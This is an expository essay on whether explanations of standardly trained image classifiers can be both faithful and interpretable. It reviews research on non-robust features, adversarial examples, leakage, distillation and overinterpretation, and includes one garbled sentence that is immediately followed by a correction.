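# Can explanations of standardly trained neural networks be both faithful and interpretable?

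## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network that classifies images is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes the brightness of each pixel in an image and returns a score for each possible label. An automatic procedure sets the weights from examples, so nobody writes down the rule that connects pixels to labels, and anyone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer has to work it out afterwards. Interpretability research tries to do this, and the explanations it produces include heat maps laid over the image, lists of concepts and written reasons.

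In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT (2019) argued that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because ordinary networks rely on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. If they are right, an explanation that people can follow must leave out some of the patterns behind the network's decision, so it won't be faithful. In their view, better explanation methods alone cannot solve this problem, and the training has to change.

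### Training, attribution and adversarial examples

One example is a network that sorts small photographs into dogs and cats, which Mądry used in his talk *Are All Features Created Equal?* to present the 2019 work he co-authored. Standard training adjusts the network's weights over many passes through a set of labelled photographs, only to make the average prediction error as small as possible.

Ilyas and colleagues describe what such a network learns in terms of features, which they define as functions that turn an image into a number. How furry the animal looks is a feature, and so is a faint grid of pixel values that has no name. In a deep network, they take the features to be the activations of the second-to-last layer, and the last layer classifies the image using a weighted sum of them. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and scale every feature f to have mean zero and variance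 one. Then f is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) over the images x in the data is at least some positive number ρ. A useful feature lowers the training error whether or not anyone can name it, so standard training does not favor furriness over an equally predictive grid.

A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, without changing the network. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with the "intrinsic" approach, whose followers hold that only models designed to be explained can be explained. The most common post-hoc explanation is an attribution, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the prediction. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map.

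The simplest attribution is the input gradient. Let the score s(x) be the network's log-odds of dog against cat for the photograph x. The input gradient has one number per pixel value, gᵢ = ∂s/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. Where gᵢ is large, slight brightening or darkening changes the score a lot. People who read the input gradient as an explanation assume that large gradients mark, with some noise, the parts of the image that matter for the task. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, states this assumption explicitly.

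The same gradients can be used to fool the network. For a small change δ to the image, the score moves by roughly the sum of gᵢ · δᵢ over all pixel values. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that the gradients have an average size of 0.1. Changing one value from 0 to 1 would then shift the log-odds by only about 0.1. But moving all 3,072 values by 0.01, each in the direction that favours "cat", would shift the log-odds by about 3, enough to lower the probability of "dog" from 95% to slightly below 50%. The photograph would look the same to a person. An image altered like this so that the network misclassifies it is called an adversarial example.

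Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the perturbation in an adversarial example reverses a feature that is useful on ordinary photographs. Most researchers had long taken adversarial examples for quirks of the network. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature *robust* if it stays correlated with the correct label, on average, even after an adversary has made the worst change to each image from a permitted set Δ. A *non-robust* feature is useful on ordinary data, but the permitted changes can reverse its correlation with the label. The definition doesn't require that people can understand a feature, and it involves people only through Δ, which researchers limit to changes too small to affect a human judgement. Ilyas, posting as andrew_ilyas in an online discussion of the paper, likewise argued that without people in the loop, there is no good reason for a classifier to distinguish robust features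 from non-robust ones.

### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation can look right and be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it represents the process by which the model reached its prediction. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to image models. For example, a heat map that highlights a dog's ears and snout is plausible, but its faithfulness depends on whether the network used those features, and its plausibility is no evidence that the network did.

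Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also doubt that usefulness is a good test of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in a courtroom, where a judge may read an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

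So what would count as a test? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests then in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. Heat maps need this, and it licenses the erasure test: delete the parts with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes.

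They do not endorse all of these assumptions, and the independence assumption seems especially doubtful for a network in which an ear counts only when there is a snout below it. A photograph of a dog and its adversarial copy are nearly identical, yet the network classifies one as a dog and the other as a cat. By the assumption about similar inputs, the network's reasoning must differ between the two, so faithful explanations must differ too. But a person looking at the photographs can find nothing that the difference between the explanations could refer to.

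Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. Explanations are approximations that lose information, so they expect that every method will prove unfaithful on some inputs. They propose assessing the degree of faithfulness for particular tasks and regions of the input space instead. Under the strict definition, "no explanation is faithful" is true of nearly any model, however it was trained, so we learn little from it about standard training in particular.

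*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition that makes the degrees explicit. The paper was written for Guide Labs, which builds the sort of model it recommends. It defines faithfulness relative to a tolerance ξ and a stated family of interventions, which are changes that someone makes to the input or to the network's internal variables. The definition has two conditions, agreement and validity.

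*Agreement* means that the scores predict the intervention's effect. If a heat map gives the dog's ear a score of 2.0, covering the ear should lower the log-odds by 2.0, give or take ξ. If the log-odds fall by only 0.3, the map is off by 1.7. The input gradient may fail to agree because it measures the slope at a single point. Covering an ear changes the input a lot, and the slope predicts the effect only if the network's response is close to linear over that change. Standard training does not favor a near-linear response.

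*Validity* requires that training has prepared the network for the inputs the intervention produces, either by including inputs of that kind or in some other way. If a grey rectangle is placed over the ear in a photograph, a network that was never trained on images with grey rectangles may respond to the rectangle as much as to the missing ear. The drop in the score then does not measure what the ear contributed. A network trained on randomly masked photographs does not have this problem.

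Anyone can measure agreement on any network, but validity depends partly on how the network was trained. If the chosen intervention is removal, and standard training never includes removal, then no removal-based explanation of a standard network can be faithful, however well its scores predict the effects of removal. A critic could fairly reply that this settles by definition what should be an empirical question. Standard training does not include adversarial perturbations either, so someone could dismiss a network's response to them as equally uninformative. Ilyas and colleagues' argument requires that the perturbations alter patterns which occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them, and they ran experiments to show this.

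### The argument in steps

Ilyas and colleagues make the claim about explanations in a few sentences of their 2019 paper. In the introduction they write that the search for explanations both meaningful and faithful "cannot be pursued independently from the training of the models themselves". In the conclusion they add that people should not expect such explanations as long as models rely on non-robust features. They give the fullest version in their blog post, also called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue there that an explanation of a standardly trained network's prediction either highlights the non-robust features, and is not fully meaningful to people, or hides them, and is not fully faithful.

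Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Networks that come out of standard training rely on features that people cannot interpret.
2. A faithful explanation of such a network must show those features.
3. When researchers constrain an explanation to make it interpretable, for instance by smoothing a heat map, those features drop out of it.
4. No redescription after training makes the features interpretable.
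5. A change to the training can stop the network from relying on them.

Experiments directly support the premise about reliance. Ilyas and colleagues state that they do not claim every adversarial example comes from a non-robust feature, but the argument requires only that networks make substantial use of some such features.

What a faithful explanation must show depends on how much non-robust features contribute to the network's decisions. If they contributed very little to each decision, an explanation could omit them and still predict nearly everything the network does. A participant in the online discussion asked whether an explanation method would still be worth having if it were unfaithful 10% of the time. andrew_ilyas replied that nobody could conclusively say which kind of feature mattered more, and pointed to an experiment in which a network seemed to rely more on the non-robust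 kind. What an explanation must show also depends on which interventions it is supposed to cover. An explanation meant only to predict what happens when someone covers the ear, or swaps the head for a cat's, may not need to mention a pattern that matters for changes of 0.01 in brightness. The phrase "not fully" in the blog post allows for this, unlike the blunter statements of the claim.

The 2019 paper says that constraints on explanations hide features that are predictive for the network. In slides for another lecture, Mądry wrote more cautiously that post-hoc interpretations "may mask" features that models depend on. Whether a constraint hides such features needs checking for each method, since smoothing a heat map might remove only noise.

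The weakest link seems to me-free inspection to be the one about redescription, which Ilyas and colleagues never argue for separately.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "The weakest link is the premise about redescription, which Ilyas and colleagues never argue for separately."]

Their abstract calls the features brittle "and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", which infers what people can understand from what they can see. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but with instruments they can detect it, name it and reason about it. A pattern that is invisible in a photograph might likewise become intelligible once someone isolates the internal variable that responds to it. In the online discussion, answering a question about transfer between datasets, Ilyas allowed that non-robust features might make up higher-order ones such as "eyes" or "line". Gorton and Lewis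 (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explore another possible cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions that interfere. If they are right, some of what looks incomprehensible may be ordinary features that overlap, which a good enough method could separate after training.

The remedy can change the training objective, the data or the architecture. Adversarial training changes the objective by replacing the ordinary error on each photograph with the error after the worst permitted perturbation, which penalizes reliance on non-robust features. The resulting network still has to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it with the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods.

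### Three versions of the claim

Researchers have drawn conclusions of quite different strength from this argument, and the same evidence can sink one and leave another untouched.

The strongest version of the claim is that no explanation of a standardly trained network can be both faithful and interpretable. Mądry put it this way in a talk: "No hope for interpretable models without intervention at training time". One good counterexample would refute this. It would need a standardly trained network that relies on non-robust features, an explanation computed after training whose scores predict the effects of interventions on those features, and people who can recognise what the explanation refers to and reason with it. An explanation that met these conditions only by ignoring the non-robust features would not count.

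A narrower version of the claim limits the impossibility to maps over input pixels. A heat map can show where a pattern lies but not what the pattern is, so a faithful map of a faint, scattered feature will look like noise. Refuting this version would require a pixel map of a standard network that people can read and that passes the agreement test for small changes as well as large ones. Successful explanations in terms of internal variables would not refute it.

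The most modest version of the claim is that standard training does not guarantee explanations that are both faithful and interpretable. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs hold that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but that nothing in standard training secures the conditions for success. In the 2024 position paper, Madsen and colleagues add that nobody can prove a great post-hoc method will never appear, and that without guarantees nobody could recognise it if it did. A single success would not refute the claim about guarantees. That would take a proof, for some post-hoc method and some stated family of interventions, that standard training always produces networks which the method explains faithfully and in terms people can use. The worry about recognition is easier to answer, because a reliable test of a finished network would let people tell good explanations from bad ones case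 by case, even without a guarantee from training.

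## Evidence that standard networks use features people cannot see

Adversarial examples alone don't prove that ordinary networks classify images partly by patterns people cannot see. Tiny changes to an image might fool a network just because its output happens to jump at certain points, even if the patterns they add have nothing to do with dogs or cats. Ilyas and colleagues designed experiments to tell these two possibilities apart.

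### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Their formal definitions compare how a feature behaves on ordinary images with how it behaves under attack. With labels and features scaled as before, let E stand for the average over D, the distribution that the images x and labels y come from. A feature f is *ρ-useful* for a positive number ρ if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so its average measures how strongly the feature correlates with the label.

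For robustness, let δ be a change to the image x from the permitted set Δ(x). In most of the experiments below, the set contains every change whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values) is at most some limit ε. The feature is *γ-robustly useful* for a positive number γ if

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with the minimum over all δ in Δ(x)

The minimum corresponds to the worst permitted change to each image. A *useful but non-robust* feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but it is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so its average under attack is negative.

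Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for linear features, which just add up the pixel values with fixed weights. Let a be the list of weights, scaled to length one, and let s be the standard deviation of the weighted sum a · x from image to image. If pixel values are measured from their average, the feature is f(x) = a · x / s. An adversary with limit ε can lower y · f(x) by ε / s on any image, so

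usefulness under attack = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε / s

Two patterns that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the label are equally useful on ordinary photographs. One of them, perhaps overall brightness, varies a lot between photographs and has s = 5. If ε is 0.5, the adversary can lower its correlation by only 0.1, to 0.2. The other is a faint pattern with s = 0.5, and the adversary can lower its correlation by 1.0, to −0.7.

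Goh then looked for such features in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. He took the main patterns of variation among photographs of trucks and frogs and found that fine-grained patterns were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones. No single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust, but he could build features that were by adding up many non-robust patterns, each of which barely predicts the label. The sum predicts the label well, but an adversary can still reverse its prediction. Goh considers these features closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

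He also found a construction that they had not intended. If someone mixes a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one, the mixture predicts the label, and an adversary can reverse its prediction by changing the useless part. The mixture is useful and non-robust under the definition, although people might be able to see everything predictive in it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous because it covers all possible functions. Every robust feature then has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on real data and differs only elsewhere, so every dataset has non-robust features under this definition.

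The MIT team accepted Goh's point in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) and agreed that the field needs a more precise definition. The existing definition alone therefore can't show that networks use patterns people cannot see. The experiments are more likely to show this, because they involve features that one trained network has learned and another can learn again.

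### Rebuilding the training photographs

If non-robust features make networks brittle, then standard training on photographs without those features should produce a robust network. Nobody can edit the features out by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network that relied little on them because it had been adversarially trained. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 as follows.

1. They trained a network adversarially against changes of length up to 0.5.
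2. They ran a training photograph x through this network and recorded the activations of its second-to-last layer.
3. They picked another training photograph at random, whatever its label, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x.
4. They gave the adjusted photograph the label of x, and did the same for every photograph in the training set.
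5. They trained a new network on the rebuilt photographs in the standard way and tested it on ordinary ones.

Each reconstruction starts from a randomly chosen photograph so that the features the robust network ignores don't help predict the new label. Those features should stay roughly as they were in the starting photograph, which has no systematic relation to that label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the photographs again using a standardly trained network instead of the robust one.

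| How the tested network was trained | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack, length 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, photographs rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
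| Standard training, photographs rebuilt with a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training produced a very brittle network from the original photographs but a moderately robust one from photographs rebuilt with the robust network, so the data clearly contribute to the brittleness. The control, which used photographs rebuilt with a standard network, is more interesting for explanations. These photographs look more like their random starting points than like the photographs whose labels they carry, so most of them seem mislabelled. A new network trained on them still classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. Results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the one used for rebuilding, so the rebuilt photographs probably did not merely encode the old network's weights.

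The robustness figures have held up less well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy against changes of length 0.5 was about 19%, and it fell to about 8% when they trained without randomly flipping and cropping the photographs. When the attack could instead change every pixel value by up to 4/255, accuracy was about 12%. They concluded that filtering the data is not enough to make a network robust. This does not contradict the finding that networks can learn from photographs whose labels look wrong.

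### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues' other dataset isolates the perturbations themselves.

1. They trained a standard network on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph x they chose a target class t. In the *random-target* version, t was any class with equal probability. In the *fixed-target* version, t was always the next class in the list, so that every bird got the target "cat" and every deer got the target "dog".
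3. They searched for an altered photograph within distance ε of x on which the network's error for the label t was as small as possible. For CIFAR-10, ε was 0.5 and the search took 100 steps.
4. They labelled the altered photograph t.
5. They trained a new network on these photographs alone, in the standard way, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, moves each value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. To a person, every label in the fixed-target training set looks wrong, with birds labeled as cats and deer as dogs.

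| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet consists of larger photographs, which Ilyas and colleagues sorted into nine broad groups of animals. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so all the networks learned a great deal.

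Since the new network did much better than chance on ordinary photographs, the perturbations must contain something that real photographs of the target class also contain. If they exploited only accidents of the original network, such as a large weight on a direction in pixel space that has no connection with real dogs, the search would have moved the photographs along that direction and the new network would have learned to rely on it. The new network would then have done no better than chance on ordinary photographs.

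The fixed-target result is stronger evidence than the random-target result, although its accuracies are lower. With random targets, the visible content of a photograph does not predict the label, so the new network has little to learn from except the perturbation. A critic could say that it used invisible patterns only because it had nothing better to use. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the label very well, since images that look like deer, for example, are labelled "dog". A network that learned only this visible rule would mislabel nearly every ordinary photograph.

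To test how far the new network had learned the visible rule, Ilyas and colleagues ran it on ordinary photographs whose labels they had shifted in the same way, so that "dog" was the right answer for a deer. Its predictions matched the shifted labels 16.2% of the time and the true labels 43.7% of the time. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the new network's predictions matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the true labels 5.8% of the time. Small perturbations rarely change an adversarially trained network's prediction, so these perturbations added no strong signal for the target class, and the new network learned the visible rule instead.

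The fixed-target result also rules out Goh's mixtures. The perturbation would reverse only the useless part of a mixture and leave the predictive part paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned such features would fail on ordinary photographs.

Other networks use these patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target photographs made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these photographs, as one would expect if the networks shared features. The paper also includes a mathematical analysis of brittleness for data drawn from two Gaussian distributions.

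### Leaks, bugs and distillation

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. Its overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that Goh and Nakkiran each wrote their own version of the relabelling experiment and reproduced the effect. Both were sceptical at first, and none of the commenters reported a failed replication. The disagreement was mostly about what the effect means.

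One worry is that the perturbations carry faint traces of visible features. For example, a robust feature might equal +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an adversary might be able to shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature's average agreement with the new labels is zero. When the adversary shifts every photograph towards its new label, the agreement rises to 0.1. This agreement is small but consistent across the dataset, so a network could learn from it.

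*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much such traces could explain. Goh took ten linear features, whose robustness he could verify mathematically, from a robust classifier. Using only those features, he trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs. This is a lower bound on the effect of leakage, because more complicated robust features could leak too. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total in Ilyas and colleagues' paper is 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share than his comparison suggests.

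With fixed targets, Goh's classifier reached only 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, because a small nudge doesn't reverse a feature's agreement with the swapped labels. For the cat and dog feature, a nudge of 0.1 raises that agreement only from −1 to −0.9, so a classifier that learns from it still predicts the wrong class. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues had claimed.

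Nakkiran made a different objection, that some adversarial examples are accidents. He looked for perturbations that would make one network choose the target class while ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still gave the correct answer. A pattern typical of the target class should also push the other ten networks toward that class, so this search tends to avoid such patterns. With a limit on the perturbations' Euclidean length, the resulting examples fooled the original network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary adversarial examples on the new network.

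He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation. His Euclidean limit was 2.5, five times the one in the original paper, and he also tried a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

| Experimenter | Perturbations | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary, Euclidean limit | 43.7% | 16.2% |
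| Nakkiran | Ordinary, Euclidean limit | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | Built to avoid shared patterns, Euclidean limit | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran | Ordinary, limit on each value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran | Built to avoid shared patterns, limit on each value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the specially built perturbations, the new network learned the visible rule and almost nothing else. So it is easy to make adversarial examples without useful features. Engstrom and colleagues replied that useful non-robust features would remain a problem even if someone eliminated all examples of this kind.

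In their reply, they also cite the check with shifted labels as evidence that networks follow the non-robust features more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures suggest this is less general. When he limited the change to each pixel value, the network trained on ordinary perturbations followed the visible rule 40.4% of the time and the non-robust features 23.7% of the time. The second figure is still far above the 2.5% for a network that had only the visible rule to learn from. Networks seem to pick up the non-robust features in every version of the experiment with ordinary perturbations, but how strongly they prefer them depends on the set-up.

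Nakkiran also showed that a network can be brittle even when the task has a simple, robust solution. He generated images that were all black or all white, added a little noise to the pixels, and flipped 10% of the labels. A simple classifier can separate black from white even if an adversary changes every pixel value by 0.9. A deep network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, classified almost every test image differently when an adversary changed the values by just 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

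An explanation meant to predict the effect of every tiny change has to include accidents like this, and a person could find nothing in the data that corresponds to them, but an explanation of how the network classifies ordinary photographs could perhaps leave them out. Nakkiran describes the gradient that an attack follows as the sum of a part that carries features and a random part. If that is right, some of what looks like noise in a standard network's gradients may well be noise.

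Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the training photographs, after which it classified 63.1% of the test photographs correctly. Wallace then relabelled the training photographs with the network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 it had got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs classified 49.7% of the ordinary test set correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

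Wallace explains successful learning from absurd labels as distillation, in which one network learns what another has learned by training on its outputs. Labels that come from a trained network carry information about that network, even when they are all wrong. This is surely true, so successful learning from such labels does not by itself show that the features are invisible to people. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds, which anyone can see, with frogs and so calls a horse on grass a frog.

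They also argue that the distillation explanation restates their hypothesis. The effect carries over between architectures, so the new network must be learning features rather than copying weights. Those features predict the true labels of photographs that neither network trained on. Distillation in general also doesn't predict Nakkiran's result, where the labels matched the original network's outputs but the new network learned almost nothing useful from them. The features in the relabelling experiment are invisible because the perturbation is limited, a constraint that Wallace's photographs don't have.

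### Shortcuts that belong to one kind of training

All of these networks learned from labels. Li and colleagues thought any real feature of the world should also be useful for other kinds of learning, so they tested whether non-robust features are. They used three *self-supervised* methods, which learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden patches of a picture, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

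Their non-robust images were the kind that Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt with a standard network, not the relabelled ones. They trained a network on these images with each training method, added a linear classifier on top, and measured accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They divided this by the accuracy that the same method achieves when it trains on ordinary photographs, and reported the lowest ratio across all the methods. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.307 for the non-robust images and 0.791 for images rebuilt with a robust network. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

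Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training, but their comparison may be a little unfair to these features. In the non-robust images, what a person sees has no relation to the label, and the useful pattern is very faint. A method that learns to reconstruct images without labels is likely to learn mostly what is prominent in them, so it would probably do badly here even if the faint pattern were a real property of dogs.

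Even if Li and colleagues are right that the patterns are shortcuts that only supervised training picks up, a faithful explanation of a network that uses them must include them, because faithfulness concerns what this particular network's prediction depends on. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to backdoors. Someone can plant a meaningless mark in the training photographs of one class, such as dogs, and the network will learn to answer with that class whenever the mark appears. An explanation that left out the mark would fail to predict what happens when someone removes it, even though the mark tells us nothing about dogs and a network trained in another way would have ignored it.

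So the finding does not refute the claim that standard networks rely on features people cannot see, and it may make the problem of interpreting those features worse. Better instruments might reveal a pattern in dogs that human eyes miss, but people would have to study the network to understand a pattern that reflects the training method.

Self-supervised training doesn't seem to avoid this problem, because self-supervised networks have non-robust features of their own. When Li and colleagues built images from the non-robust features of a contrastive network, contrastive learning reached 60.02% accuracy with them and supervised learning reached 18.71%. With images built from a diffusion model's features, diffusion training reached 31.08% and supervised training 14.07%. Features from masked image modelling gave low accuracy with every training method, including 22.19% with masked image modelling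 itself and 21.65% with contrastive learning.

The supervised image classifiers in these experiments were mostly convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, and much of the work used photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Engstrom and colleagues say that some non-robust features may be learnable only by certain architectures. The percentages may differ for a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, or for a network trained on images paired with text.

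### Patterns in unaltered inputs

Evidence that networks use incomprehensible patterns does not always come from perturbations. In one of the commenters' examples in *Distill*, a network learned to classify images from their high-frequency component alone, meaning the finest detail, with all broad shapes and shading removed. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another example of models learning from data that look meaningless to people.

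Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept the pixels as they were and removed most of them. They looked for a *sufficient input subset*, a minimal set S of pixels such that

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class c, x_S is the photograph with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value, and τ is a threshold, such as 0.99. They found the subset by masking one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose masking reduced the network's confidence least. For ImageNet's larger photographs, they used gradients to mask pixels in batches.

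For three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average subset of pixels that kept the confidence at 99% contained less than 5% of the photograph, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. The networks classified such 5% subsets about as accurately as whole photographs, and were slightly more confident on average. Carter and colleagues also had four people try to classify 100 photographs with only some of the pixels showing, and report that people could not make out meaningful features in the 5% versions.

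A list of sufficient pixels is a faithful explanation in one limited sense, because the network will keep its answer if someone masks everything else. But the list is hard to interpret, because a person sees scattered dots. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that using an interpretability method with unreadable results may seem odd. They chose it to keep human visual expectations from biasing their account of what the network uses.

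The remnants are less certain evidence of how the network treats whole photographs. The validity condition that Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs place on faithful explanations may not be met here, because the network was trained on complete photographs, not ones that are 95% blank. The search also tries many subsets of the image and keeps one that preserves the prediction, which makes it somewhat like an adversarial attack that can only delete parts of the image.

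Carter and colleagues address part of this worry by training new networks only on the remnants of the training photographs and testing them on the remnants of the test photographs. These networks lost little accuracy compared with networks trained on whole photographs, and the same held for ImageNet with 10% of the pixels. Random subsets of pixels of the same size were much less informative. Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

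Wallace's point about distillation also applies here. Carter and colleagues used the original network to select the pixels that supported its own prediction, in the test photographs too. The selection could therefore convey the network's prediction even if the pixels' colours carried little information about the object. In one result that fits this reading, a network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same architecture and training data reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues take the gap to mean that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that a network might learn to rely on. Under either interpretation, the pixels that suffice for one network mostly don't suffice for another, so an explanation would have to be specific to the individual network.

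Carter and colleagues found the same behaviour in an adversarially trained network, so a network that is robust to small changes in its input can evidently still be confident without recognisable features. Averaging the outputs of several networks and randomly dropping pixels during training both helped somewhat, but they think neither can replace better training data.

Language models show something similar. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng and colleagues, 2018) introduced *input reduction*, which repeatedly deletes the word that gradients suggest matters least to the prediction, as long as the prediction stays the same. The inputs often shrank to one or two words and looked like nonsense, but the model remained as confident as before. People answered less accurately from the reduced texts than from the originals. The effect also appeared when models judged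 the sentiment of reviews and answered quiz questions.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and to oversensitivity to small changes in the input. If they are right, the reduced texts may reveal more about how models handle unfamiliar inputs than about hidden features they use in full sentences. Carter and colleagues also note that the 2018 work did not test whether the leftover words were statistically valid clues in the dataset. People can read the leftover words, unlike the scattered pixels, but knowing that these two words were enough for the model does not explain why they were.

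## A two-feature example of the conflict

Nobody can list all of a deep image network's features or calculate how much each one contributes to a decision. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a much simpler problem in which both are possible. Their theorems explain why standard training produces brittle classifiers, but they don't show that people can't understand the brittle features.

### The Gaussian model

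The model has two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of measurements drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean y · μ and covariance Σ. The list μ gives the average measurements of the positive class, and the negative class has the same averages with the signs reversed. Both classes share the covariance Σ, which describes how widely the measurements vary around their averages. As in the paper's proofs, we assume that the measurements vary independently, so Σ reduces to one variance σᵢ² for each feature.

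Standard training here means choosing the mean and covariance that make the data most probable. With enough data, this recovers the true values. The resulting classifier adds up the measurements with the weights

w = Σ⁻¹μ, or wᵢ = μᵢ / σᵢ² for each feature

and answers with the sign of the total. A feature that varies very little within each class can therefore get a large weight even when its two class averages are close together. The classifier in effect measures each feature in units of its own spread, while the adversary's limit applies to the plain Euclidean length of the change. A change that is small for the adversary can be enormous for the classifier.

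Theorem 1 makes this precise for an adversary who pays a price C for the size of each change. The attack raises the standard model's loss by

the sum over all features of (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ² − 1))² − 1

For a fixed total variance, the rise in loss is smallest when all the variances are equal. For example, with variances of 1 and 0.01 and C = 200, the loss rises by 3.01, of which the narrow feature accounts for 3.00. If the same total variance were split evenly, the loss would rise by only 0.04.

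The averages μ don't appear in this formula. The loss measures how improbable the data are under the model, not how often the model misclassifies them, so a narrow feature with the same average in both classes would add just as much to the loss. Theorem 1 is about brittleness, whether or not the brittle feature helps with classification.

Theorem 2 describes adversarial training, which in this model means choosing the mean and covariance that make the data most probable after the attack. The learned mean is still the true one, but each learned variance becomes

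rᵢ = σᵢ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σᵢ²/λ + σᵢ⁴/4)

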